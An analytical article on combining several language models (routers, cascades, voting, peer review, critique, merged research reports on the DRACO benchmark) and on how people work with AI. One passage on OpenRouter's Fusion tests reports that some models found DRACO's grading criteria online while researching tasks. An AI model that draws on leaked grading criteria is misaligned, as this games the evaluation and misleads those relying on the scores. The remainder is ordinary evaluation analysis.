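Early users had mixed opinions of Fugu-Ultra, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026). Several called it slow, though developers found its code reviews about as good as those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. One user had Fugu-Ultra and Opus each build a simple game. Fugu-Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the user preferred Opus's result.

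### Why Chen's routers gained almost nothing

Chen trained routers on the mixture of fairly easy tests, where choosing perfectly among the 15 models would have added 4.4 points. On questions held back from training, a simple router based on word frequencies and subject scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. The router captured about 9% of the possible gain, with a 95% interval from −67% to 50%, so it may have lowered accuracy or captured as much as half the gain.

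More elaborate routers did no better. One that predicted each model's chance of success more flexibly did slightly worse than always using the best single model, with a loss equal to 9% of the gain from perfect choice. Another, trained to name the best model for each question directly, had a loss equal to 127% of that gain. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini each question with a summary of every model's strengths and asked it to choose. It chose the best single model every time, so it gained nothing.

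Chen's explanation is that when the leading models disagree, the question's wording gives little indication of which one is right. But the experiment is narrow. It used one set of 480 questions, some of which had to be held back from training for testing, and no router was trained on the larger 67-model data because it lacked the questions' text.

Sakana AI trained on a much larger collection, with repeated attempts by every worker, which makes it easier to distinguish reliable successes from lucky ones. Different models also led on its benchmarks, whereas a single model already got most of Chen's questions right. A router can gain a good deal from recognizing the kind of task when the best model depends on it. Fugu seems to do this, as it relied mostly on GPT-5.5 for Terminal Bench and on Gemini for GPQA Diamond, where those models led.

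In a small experiment, choosing a model by type of task captured most of the possible gain over the best single model. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, had 14 models answer 294 questions twice and gave credit only when a model was right both times. The best model got 245 right. For 29 of the 49 questions it missed, at least one other model was right. Assigning one model to each type of task in advance recovered 21 of those 29, leaving eight for a router that looks at individual questions. The fixed table of assignments that Lee adopted got 262 questions right and cost $3.33, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

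Lee also found that 5.4% of the individual results changed between the two runs, even though the set-up was the same, so a router trained on a single run learns partly from random variation.

### Tests by outside researchers

Routers are hard to compare when each research group tests its own method on its own models. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) made an early attempt at a common test by publishing more than 405,000 recorded model outputs. Two methods from that period, FrugalGPT (a 2023 cascade) and RouteLLM (a 2024 router that chooses between a strong and a weak model), now serve mainly as points of comparison.

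*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested them with newer models. The part of the study that considers cost used a pool of 13 large models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and questions from ten datasets.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRouter's automatic router | 49.7 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7 |
| Best single model (GPT-5) | 66.0 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7 |
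| Best router tested (Avengers-Pro) | 68.6 |
| Best model for each dataset, known afterwards | 69.2 |
| Perfect choice for each question | 85.7 |

The best router captured about 13% of the possible gain, close to the 9% that Chen measured. Like Fugu, it scored slightly below the fixed list with one model per dataset. Avengers-Pro is an automated rule of thumb that sorts questions into 64 groups by the similarity of their text and uses whichever models did well on each group. Several of its developers also helped create the benchmark. OpenRouter's router chose from its own, larger pool, which included GPT-5, and its average leaves out the one dataset that required tools.

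RouteLLM chose between GPT-5 and a cheaper Qwen model, and nearly all its gain came from two of the ten datasets. On the other eight, it scored within 0.6 points of GPT-5. One of the two consists of short factual questions, on which Qwen beat GPT-5 by about six points. The other tests instruction following, and there RouteLLM beat both of its models, so its choices must have reflected some difference among the questions within that set.

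Routing is hardest when only a few models get a question right. In a separate test with 20 small models, Li and colleagues found that two leading routers chose a model with a right answer less than a quarter of the time when at most three models had one. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that the routers it tested chose models in nearly the same proportions on hard questions as on all questions. This suggests a likely reason for the failures, which is that routers had mostly learned which models are strong overall.

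*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 routers, each with its own pool of models, on 8,400 questions. GPT-5, which the study treats as a router because it chooses among OpenAI's models, had the highest accuracy, at 74.0%, and cost $14.02 per thousand questions. Microsoft's Azure router reached 68.1% for $0.54. The pools differ, so these scores reflect the available models as well as the choices among them. Most routers did about as well as the best model in their own pool, and two of them cut costs by roughly 35% while losing less than 2% in accuracy.

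Many of these routers also chose a different model when a question was reworded. The test was harsh, though, because Lu and colleagues asked for extreme rewording, including versions full of typing errors.

Poor training can produce a router that looks accurate without having learned anything from the questions. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a small model was the correct choice for 79.3% of the questions. A router trained on random numbers instead of the questions' features always chose that model, so it was 79.3% accurate. The router trained on the actual features was 78.7% accurate on familiar kinds of questions but only 39.2% accurate on medical exam questions, where it kept choosing the small model. Its decisions depended mainly on question length.

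Better-designed routers also have trouble with unfamiliar questions. When only accuracy counted, none of those in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) beat the best single model on questions unlike their training data. The choice of models may matter more than the router. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) built a router that avoided three common faults, such as ignoring difficulty, but on a well-chosen pair of models it performed about as well as choosing at random. Adding more models to the pair gained at most one point, even with perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty.

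The independent results therefore support a modest version of Sakana AI's claim. A router can beat the best single model when the work covers several kinds of task and different models are best at different kinds, but a list of which model to use for each kind gives most of the same gain. The results give little reason to expect a router to find the one model that is right on a particular question.

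### Passing on the doubtful answers

A cascade can use more information than a router because the cheap model has already answered the question. Chen asked GPT-5-nano each question five times and used the agreement among its answers as the confidence score. If the answers disagreed too much, Chen sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8. On their own, GPT-5-nano scored 74.8% and Opus scored 92.1%.

The fair comparison is with a method that spends the same money but passes on questions at random. Let e be the share of questions passed on, a the cheap model's accuracy, and w the share of the passed-on questions that it got wrong. Let s be the strong model's overall accuracy and s′ its accuracy on the passed-on questions. Then

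advantage = e(w − (1 − a)) + e(s′ − s).

The first term is positive if the cheap model is wrong more often on the questions it passes to the strong model than on all questions. The second is usually negative, because those questions tend to be hard for the strong model too.

For example, suppose a cheap model has 75% accuracy and a strong one has 92%. The cascade sends 30% of the questions to the strong model. The cheap model was wrong on 70% of these, and the strong model gets 80% of them right. The first term is 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.135, and the second is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.92) = −0.036, so the advantage is about 10 points. The cascade scores 90%, compared with 80% for sending a random 30% of the questions to the strong model.

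Chen measured an advantage of 11.4 points over random mixing on questions not used to set the threshold. Because the comparison is not with Opus alone, the result mostly shows that the cascade is a good use of money. The advantage depends on the confidence score. In Chen's test, a right answer from GPT-5-nano had a higher score than a wrong one about 90% of the time, counting ties as half. When Chen added noise until this fell to 51%, barely better than chance, the advantage shrank to 1.2 points.

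Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, selected models from a pool of eight and chose the thresholds for each cascade. Two-model cascades raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over selecting a single model, depending on the benchmark. In simulations with very reliable confidence scores, adding a third or later model gave further gains on four of the five benchmarks.

Only some models' stated confidence is good enough to use. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading students' work, in which a small model gave a grade and stated how confident it was. The Claude cascade cost 76% less than using the large model for everything. The Gemini cascade graded measurably worse than the large Gemini model alone, because the small model's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes. A buyer can check for this in advance by giving the small model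 a few hundred tasks with known answers and seeing whether its confidence drops when it is wrong.

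## Merging the answers of several models

Routers and cascades are designed to avoid paying for unnecessary answers. Other combinations collect several answers to every question and produce one result from them. This costs more, but the software can detect where the answers differ, which a router can only predict beforehand.

### Voting

In a vote, each model answers separately, software groups the matching answers, and the largest group wins. The method suits questions whose answers can match exactly, such as a letter or a number.

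The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for voting in 1785. Suppose three models answer yes/no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three models are right or exactly two of them are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five such models, it is right 83.7% of the time. If the models always give the same answer, the vote is right 70% of the time, no matter how many there are. The improvement also requires each model to be right more than half the time. With three independent models at 40%, the vote is right only 35.2% of the time.

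When models differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model, even if their errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. Weighting the votes prevents this. The best weight for an independent model with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives the strong model 2.20 and the weaker ones 0.41 each. The weaker two can never outvote the strong one, so the weighted vote always matches its answer.

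An unweighted vote is often less accurate than the best model in the group. Chen formed all 455 trios from the pool of 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 2 points worse on the fairly easy questions and 10 points worse on MMLU-Pro. Trios with less correlated errors seemed to do better on MMLU-Pro, but the effect was not statistically significant.

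Nananukul and Kejriwal had twelve models vote on 3,076 medical questions. The vote scored 88.0% and the best single model 88.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce, but asking all twelve cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one. At least one model was right on 96.5% of the questions, so always picking a correct answer when there was one would have scored about 8 points more than the best model. The researchers then scored every possible group of the models. The best group had four models and scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost of the best model, but the researchers could identify it only by looking at the results.

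Forecasts gave a similar result. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, had language models predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while fundraising was still under way. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and the projects were ranked by their wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated with the actual one at 0.74. Combining the top three models, or all 20, gave a lower correlation. Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71 alone, gave 0.77, but the gain was not statistically significant.

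The comparison is somewhat unfair to the combinations, because nobody knew that Gemini was the best forecaster until the projects had closed. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, the new ranking of the models correlated with the first at only about 0.54. An investor who had to pick one model in advance might well have picked a weaker one, and averaging several gives some protection against that.

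### Different models or the same one again

If weak models make the combined answer worse, one remedy is to drop them and ask the best model several times. Its answers will vary because language models choose their words partly at random. The dispute over whether this works better than mixing models goes back to Mixture-of-Agents, a method that Junlin Wang and colleagues published in 2024. It arranges models in layers, and the models in each layer after the first read the previous layer's answers before writing their own.

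In 2025 Wenzhe Li and colleagues tested an alternative called Self-MoA, which draws all the answers from the single best model. According to Chen, they found that it often beat a mixture of different models. They attributed this to a trade-off between quality and diversity. It is useful that different models make different errors, but weaker models lower accuracy, so mixing helps only when the models are about equally good.

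Chen tested that condition with six models whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 86.5%. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 between different models. Merging three answers from different models beat merging three from the best model by 2.7 points, averaged over 60 random divisions of the samples. The lead ranged from 1 to 5 points, but the divisions reused the same answers, so they are not independent confirmations. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more alike, the lead was 2 points and not statistically significant.

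These results are compatible with Li's. Three equally good models are better than three attempts by one of them, but the advantage is small, and a weak third model can cancel it.

### Models that score one another

Two good essays will rarely match word for word, so software can't count votes for them. It can instead ask the models to grade the candidates and return the one with the highest grade. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, call their version LLM-PeerReview, after the way academics review one another's papers. With four models, it works as follows:

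1. Each model answers the question.
2. The software shuffles the four answers and shows them to each model in overlapping groups of three.
3. The model scores every answer in the group, then scores the group again in reverse order, because models tend to favour answers in certain positions.
4. Each answer now has six scores from each model. The software averages them, averages again across the models, and returns the answer with the highest result.

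A weighted version also estimates and corrects for each model's systematic scoring errors, such as giving a 4 when the score inferred from the other models is 3.

The researchers tried the method on four small models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The AlpacaEval scores are low because a judge model decided whether each response was better than a reference answer.

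| | TriviaQA (facts) | GSM8K (school math) | MATH (harder math) | AlpacaEval (instructions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, best on average | 62.5 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 62.7 |
| Best model on each set | 75.3 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 65.9 |
| LLM-PeerReview | 76.9 | 92.7 | 69.5 | 30.4 | 67.4 |

LLM-PeerReview beat the best single model by 4.7 points on average, but a fixed rule that sends factual questions to Llama 3.1 and everything else to Qwen2.5 would have gained 3.2 of those points. The other 1.5 points require 32 scoring prompts per question in addition to the four answers. The weighted version of LLM-PeerReview scored slightly higher, at 67.8.

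A single judge can provide most of the gain from merging. The average score was 66.4 with Llama 3.1 as the only judge, but 62.1 with Qwen2-7B, slightly below the best member's own average. Llama was the worse of the two at answering the questions, so how well a model answers is a poor guide to how well it will judge.

### Critique and revision

In critique, one model writes a draft, another looks for faults, and one of them revises it. Unlike voting and scoring, this can produce an answer that none of the models gave at first. It can also make a correct draft wrong.

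Let a be the share of drafts that are right, c the share of wrong drafts that the review corrects, and s the share of right drafts that it spoils. Then

gain = (1 − a)c − as.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of right ones. If 70% of the drafts are right, the review raises accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. If 90% are right, it lowers accuracy by half a point, because there are fewer wrong drafts to correct and more right ones to spoil. A reviewer that improved an older model's answers may therefore make a newer, more accurate model's answers worse.

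### Discussion

In a discussion, a group of models critique one another. Each model reads the others' reasoning and answers again, until they agree or reach a limit. Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, tested a "council" of five copies of GPT-4 on 325 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Because the council used only one model, the study tests discussion but not whether combining different models helps.

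Five copies of GPT-4 answered each exam question separately. If they disagreed, a facilitator program, also using GPT-4, summarized their reasoning, wrote a question about the point in dispute, and asked them to answer the exam question again. This continued until all five gave the same answer. The final answers were right 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for a majority vote on the first answers.

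The gain came from the 65 questions on which the copies first disagreed. The majority was initially wrong on 19 of them, and discussion corrected 10 of those. It was initially right on the other 46, and discussion spoiled 2. In the terms used for critique, c was 53% and s was 4%. The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. For example, the text mentions only one spoiled answer, and the overall scores imply a net gain of ten questions, while the table implies eight.

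Shaikh and colleagues emphasize that the council never reached the right answer unless at least one member had given it at the start. This resembles the limit that the co-failure rate sets on choosing among answers, but there is little evidence that the limit also applies to discussion. On seven of the ten questions that every copy first got wrong, all five gave the same wrong answer, so no discussion took place. Only the other three questions test whether discussion can find an answer that no copy had proposed.

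The council's five copies were right on about 97% of the questions they agreed on from the start, and on 83% of those they agreed on only after discussion. Every final answer was unanimous, so a user who saw only that answer could not tell whether it was one of the less reliable ones.

The vote was also a weak baseline because it used only five answers, while each further round of discussion added five more and a summary. Part of the gain may come from these additional attempts. Discussion also does not always help. Chen, Ji and colleagues ran an older debate method with their small models. It roughly matched the best model in the group on school math, with 91.8%, but scored only 47.3% on the harder problems, where the best model scored 69.3% alone.

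### Why a merged report can be better than every draft

On a multiple-choice question, a synthesizer has little to combine. It can choose one of the members' answers or reject them all, and rejecting them requires information that the members lacked.

A long report is different because it is right in some places and wrong in others. Suppose a good market overview needs ten facts. One draft contains facts 1 to 6 and another contains facts 4 to 9. Choosing either draft gives six facts, while merging them gives nine, even if the synthesizer knows nothing about the market.

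The limit on choosing among answers therefore doesn't apply to a merged report. If the synthesizer only collects facts, the report can contain any fact that appears in at least one draft. A synthesizer that also connects information from two drafts can add points that neither contains. Errors can accumulate as well, since a false claim in either draft may end up in the merged report.

### The DRACO benchmark

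The main public tests of merged reports use *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity. It has 100 research tasks in ten fields, including finance, law, medicine and shopping. Perplexity started with real requests from users who had shown they were dissatisfied with the answer. It then removed personal details and had a model make the tasks more specific and often broader.

Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, about 39 on average. Roughly half check particular facts, and the rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and citations. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a fault. A judge model decides whether the report meets each one, and

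score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights.

Scores below zero count as zero. Suppose a task has three desirable criteria worth 20, 10 and 10 points and a penalty of 25 for a certain false claim. A report that meets the first two criteria scores 30/40, or 75%. If it also makes the false claim, it scores 5/40, or 12.5%. A synthesizer that copies everything from its drafts therefore risks losing more points than it gains.

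The scores depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's own Deep Research product, running on Claude Opus 4.6, came first with all three judges but scored 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4 with GPT-5.2 and 75.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems kept the same order across judges but the rest did not, although *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable. OpenAI's Deep Research (the o3 version) beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with the Gemini judge and lost to it by 9.3 with the Claude judge.

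### Separating the gains from Fusion

OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, used DRACO to test its Fusion product in June 2026. In Fusion, a panel of models researches a request on the web. A judge model then lists where their reports agree, where they contradict each other, and what each one found or missed. A synthesizer uses that analysis to write the final report. When a model calls Fusion, the answer often takes two to three times as long as usual.

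Four of the results in Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* can be used to separate the effects of repetition from those of variety. Opus 4.8 wrote the final report in every case where answers were merged.

| Panel | Score | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, one run, no merging | 58.8 | |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 6.7 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6 | 2.1 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 0.7 |

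Merging two runs of the same model produced 6.7 of the 9.5 points, or about 70%. Replacing the second Opus run with GPT-5.5 added much less, and the third model added almost nothing. Thomas gives no margins of error for these scores. In Microsoft's test on the same 100 tasks, the standard error of a difference was 1.9 points, so either of the last two gains could be due to chance. Their direction is consistent with Chen's finding that different models have a small advantage over one model asked repeatedly.

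Thomas concludes that much of the gain comes from the synthesis step itself. This is plausible, but the second run also did its own searches and found its own sources. Each run had a fixed allowance of searches and other tool calls, so two runs had twice the allowance of one, and Thomas suspects that Opus would have scored higher with a larger allowance. Measuring how much of the 6.7-point gain comes from synthesis would require a single Opus run with double the allowance, and another in which Opus rewrites its own single draft.

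The merged report probably left out a good deal of what the two Opus runs found. If each run met 58.8% of the criteria independently of the other, the two together would cover 83%. This is a rough estimate because it ignores weights and penalties. The merged report scored 65.5, so either the runs mostly met and missed the same criteria, or the synthesizer dropped material that one of them had found.

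The scores of single models also varied considerably between rounds. In May, Thomas (2026), in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, tested a panel of three cheaper models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The panel scored 63.8, while the best of the three scored 42.0 alone, an apparent gain of almost 22 points. In June the same panel scored 64.7 with Opus writing the final report, but the gain fell to 4.4 points, mostly because DeepSeek's own score had risen from 40.6 to 60.3. The June runs could execute code and the May runs could not, which may explain part of the change.

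Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to a panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had also barely changed the score in May, from 66.0 to 65.9. The third model raised scores on academic questions and product comparisons but lowered them on general knowledge and searches for obscure facts.

OpenRouter's highest score, 69.0, came from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 together, compared with 65.3 for Fable alone. Both figures cover only 93 tasks, because Fable's content filters blocked the other seven. On all 100 tasks, Fable could have scored anywhere from 60.7 to 67.7. The three-model panel with Opus scored 68.3, which is above the top of that range, but it is uncertain whether two merged runs of Opus beat Fable.

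Another problem was that some models found DRACO's grading criteria online while searching the web for the tasks. OpenRouter blocked the sites that hosted the criteria, and Thomas states that all the June results date from after the block. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 45.4 on the same test, so OpenRouter checked its grading against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main problem is that OpenRouter was testing a product it sells.

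Other developers have tried the same idea. TrustedRouter, which publishes its code and results, tried to reproduce the Fusion result on all 100 tasks with a panel of five models. Its report, *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion*, uses a single grading of each answer, where OpenRouter averaged three, so its scores contain more noise from the judge. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* describes a test on 21 command-line tasks, of which a merged panel solved 14 and Fable 5 alone solved 9. The panel solved six tasks that Fable did not, and Fable solved one that the panel did not. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight. Fable also ran out of time on several tasks, so the time limit may explain some of the difference.

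### Microsoft's Critique

In March 2026 Microsoft used DRACO to test Critique, the mode of Copilot's Researcher in which Claude reviews a GPT model's draft. Microsoft says the GPT model also plans the work and does the searching, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model*. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research with Opus 4.6, the best system in the original study.

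gauravanand also gives this lead as 13.88%. A lead of 7.0 points is 13.88% of about 50.4, which was Perplexity's score with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Critique's own score was therefore about 57.4, and comparing it with the 70.5 that Perplexity received from the Gemini judge would wrongly suggest that Critique lost. The judge came from the company whose model wrote the drafts, which might seem to favour Microsoft. In the original study, however, GPT-5.2 put OpenAI's o3 system about as far behind Perplexity's as the Gemini judge did.

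The timing of the tests may matter more. Microsoft tested only its own system, Researcher, and took the other scores from the February study. The other systems were tested before Perplexity published the grading criteria. Researcher was tested afterwards, so it could have found the criteria online, as OpenRouter's models later did.

Besides Claude's review, Researcher and Perplexity's product differ in their search tools, their instructions and the model that writes the draft. The 7.0-point gap reflects all these differences together, so Claude's review could account for most of it or very little. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* nevertheless presents the result as a win over single-model approaches.

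## What the person contributes to the combined result

People who use several chatbots in separate tabs do by hand the work that software does in products such as Fusion and Critique, so the result depends partly on how well they do it.

### The person's jobs

A tenant with a question about a deposit first decides which chatbots to ask. This is routing by hand, and the tenant has less to go on than a trained router because the past answers they remember were to different questions. The tenant also writes the requests. If they send ChatGPT the relevant lease clause but send Gemini only a one-line question, ChatGPT may give the better answer only because it had more information.

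Next, the tenant has to judge the replies. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people did three tasks each, and explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a model's replies affected how much they relied on it. Asking follow-up questions did not make their answers more accurate, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but a longer conversation may make people more confident without making their answers more accurate.

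When the replies conflict, the tenant can go with the majority, ask one chatbot to respond to another's objection, or look up the law. Looking up the law takes longest, but it adds evidence from outside the replies. The tenant may also copy text from one chatbot to another, and anything left out can limit the next reply. For example, a job applicant who pastes a covering letter into Claude without the job advertisement will get comments on the prose but not on whether the letter suits the job.

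### Solo ability and collaborative ability

Riedl and Weidmann measured how much people differ at this kind of work, although each person in their data had only one chatbot. They reanalyzed ChatBench, a public dataset in which 667 people answered questions drawn from a pool of 396 multiple-choice items on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more with an AI, which was randomly assigned to be either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They earned ten cents for each correct answer. Some people had to give their own answer before consulting the AI, while others could consult it immediately.

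Because people received different questions, Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, and they gave each person two abilities:

P(right alone) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(right with AI) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(κ − (b + γ)))).

Solo ability, θ, is how well a person does alone, and collaborative ability, κ, is how well they do with the AI. The question's difficulty for someone working alone is b, and γ is the change in that difficulty when the person has the AI. Suppose θ and b are both 0, so the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly alone. If κ is 1.2 and γ is 0, the chance with the AI is 77%. If γ is 0.5, because the AI helps less with this question than with most, the chance is 67%.

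The difference κ − θ is the person's boost from working with the AI. It reflects skill in wording requests, asking for clarification and deciding what to accept, but it also rises when the person copies a right answer from the AI, so a positive boost doesn't show that the person added anything.

| | With GPT-4o | With Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| AI alone | 71% | 39% |
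| Average gain over people alone | 24 points | 16 points |
| Wrong alone but right with AI | 29% | 25% |
| Right alone but wrong with AI | 8.6% | 12.3% |

The gains and the last two rows are estimates from the fitted model. Adding the gains to 55.5% gives people scores of roughly 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama. Each pairing beat its better member, by about 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. The two models scored 32 points apart on their own, but Riedl and Weidmann estimate a gap of only about six points when each worked with a person.

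Much of that narrowing is expected, because a person who is right more than half the time can make up for many of a weak model's failures. If the errors were independent and people always recognized the right answer, people would score 87% with GPT-4o and 73% with Llama, 14 points apart. By this rough standard, people got nearly all the help they could from Llama but left much of GPT-4o's help unused. Most of the harm in the GPT-4o group, 5.6 of the 8.6 points, came on questions that GPT-4o usually answers correctly, so a more accurate model would not prevent these errors.

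Solo and collaborative ability had a correlation of 0.34, so people who did better alone also tended to do better with AI. A model that gave each person two abilities also predicted held-out answers better than a model that gave each person one. However, the correlation is uncertain because three questions are too few to measure a person's solo ability well. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.79. Even at 0.79, about 38% of the variation in collaborative ability would be unrelated to solo ability (1 − 0.79²). The results still support a separate skill, but less strongly than the 0.34 correlation suggests.

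People who were less able on their own gained most from the AI, and the variance in ability was 59% smaller with AI than without it. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

### Gains beyond picking an answer

A person can improve on an AI just by knowing when to trust it. To test whether people do this, Riedl and Weidmann looked at 1,395 cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's usual answer was right, but not both. Someone who keeps their own answer 60% of the time, regardless of which answer is right, will keep 60% of their own right answers and adopt 40% of the AI's right answers. The two rates will always add up to 100% for someone who chooses this way. The actual rates added up to 147%, so people chose the right answer about 74% of the time, averaged across the two kinds of cases.

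Choosing between two answers cannot help when both are wrong, so a gain on such questions would be evidence of something more than good choosing. Riedl and Weidmann therefore looked at pairings of person and question where each partner, working alone, had less than a 50% chance of being right. Suppose the person's chance is 30% and the AI's is 40%. If the person always defers to the AI, the pair's chance is 40%. If their errors are independent and the person recognizes a right answer whenever either partner has one, it rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%, the most that choosing between two answers can achieve.

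On these questions, people with AI scored 4.6 points higher (interval 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by deferring to the more accurate partner. People whose collaborative skill was one standard deviation above average also exceeded the ceiling on choosing, by 7.0 points (0.2 to 13.5). Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation can produce answers neither partner would have reached alone. That is plausible, but the ceiling counts only one attempt by the AI, whereas a person in a conversation can ask again. In the example, a second independent attempt by the AI would raise the ceiling from 58% to 75%. Repeated attempts may therefore explain some of the excess, as they may explain some of Fusion's gain.

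For contrast, they applied the same kind of analysis to an older experiment with 1,621 people. Some answered alone, while others saw an AI's answer, its confidence and usually an explanation, but could not reply to the AI. The AI was a program trained for each task, not a chatbot.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law school admission questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
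| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People with advice | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

People with advice had a higher average score than people alone or the AI alone, but they did worse than people alone on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong. They achieved 21% to 38% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought. There were only 20 law school questions, so their lead over the AI on those might not hold with a different set.

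In the chat data, by contrast, people improved even on questions the AI "could not solve alone". Riedl and Weidmann attribute the difference to conversation. But they counted a question as unsolvable if the AI was right in no more than half of its test runs, so the AI may sometimes have given people the right answer, whereas the advice experiment always showed them a wrong one. The tasks and AI systems also differed. A cleaner test would give everyone the same questions and the same AI, but let only half of them reply to it.

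### Taking the AI's point of view

Some people may collaborate better with AI because they think about what information it has and what it still needs. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know or intend theory of mind. Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 rate each person's messages for signs of this ability, such as filling a gap in what the AI had been told. People with higher ratings performed better with AI, but the link between ratings and performance without AI could have been due to chance. The AI's replies also tended to be better on questions where a person's messages showed more perspective-taking than was usual for that person.

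This evidence is observational. A well-specified request may get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about the AI's point of view, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of clear requests from that of perspective-taking. Their main rating also counts greetings and thanks as signs of theory of mind, although a narrower rating that excluded them gave the same pattern. GPT-4.1 graded both the messages and the AI's replies, so its biases could have affected both sets of scores. An experiment that taught a random half of the participants to take the AI's perspective could provide stronger evidence.

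Another limitation is that both models date from 2024, and stronger ones would leave people less to add on multiple-choice questions like these. Each person also worked with only one model. Riedl and Weidmann explain how to extend their equation to people who use several, by splitting κ into the person's skill, the model's contribution and the fit between person and model. They could not estimate the fit, because that requires the same people to work with different models. Even the extended equation describes one person with one model at a time, whereas the tenant compares three replies to one question.

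### Better than the person, or better than both

Experiments on people working with AI have usually found a smaller benefit than the ChatBench results suggest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to combine studies that used different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

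These results don't conflict, because they use different baselines. Two tasks from one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show the difference.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with the person | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

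A hotel website that already had human reviewers would gain from giving them the AI, but would gain more from using the AI alone. The 24 and 16 points in the ChatBench results are gains over people alone, so the rougher figures of 8 and 16 are the ones comparable to the −0.23.

In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The ChatBench pairings with Llama fit this pattern, since people alone did better than Llama. The pairings with GPT-4o do not, because GPT-4o was the stronger partner and people still improved on it.

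Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. There is also an arithmetical reason why a strong partner is hard to improve on. Let u be the share of questions that only the stronger partner gets right, v the share that only the weaker one gets right, and p the chance that the person picks the right side in those cases. Compared with always following the stronger partner,

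gain = pv − (1 − p)u,

which is positive only if p is greater than u / (u + v).

If the errors were independent, u would be 33% and v 15% for the hotel reviews, so people would have to pick the right side 69% of the time to improve on the AI. Their joint score implies that they managed about 60%. For the birds, the threshold was about 61%, and they managed about 86%. For GPT-4o in ChatBench, the threshold would be about 66%, below the 74% that people achieved across both models. Likewise, the further apart the tenant's two chatbots are in accuracy, the better the tenant's judgment has to be before asking the weaker one is worthwhile.

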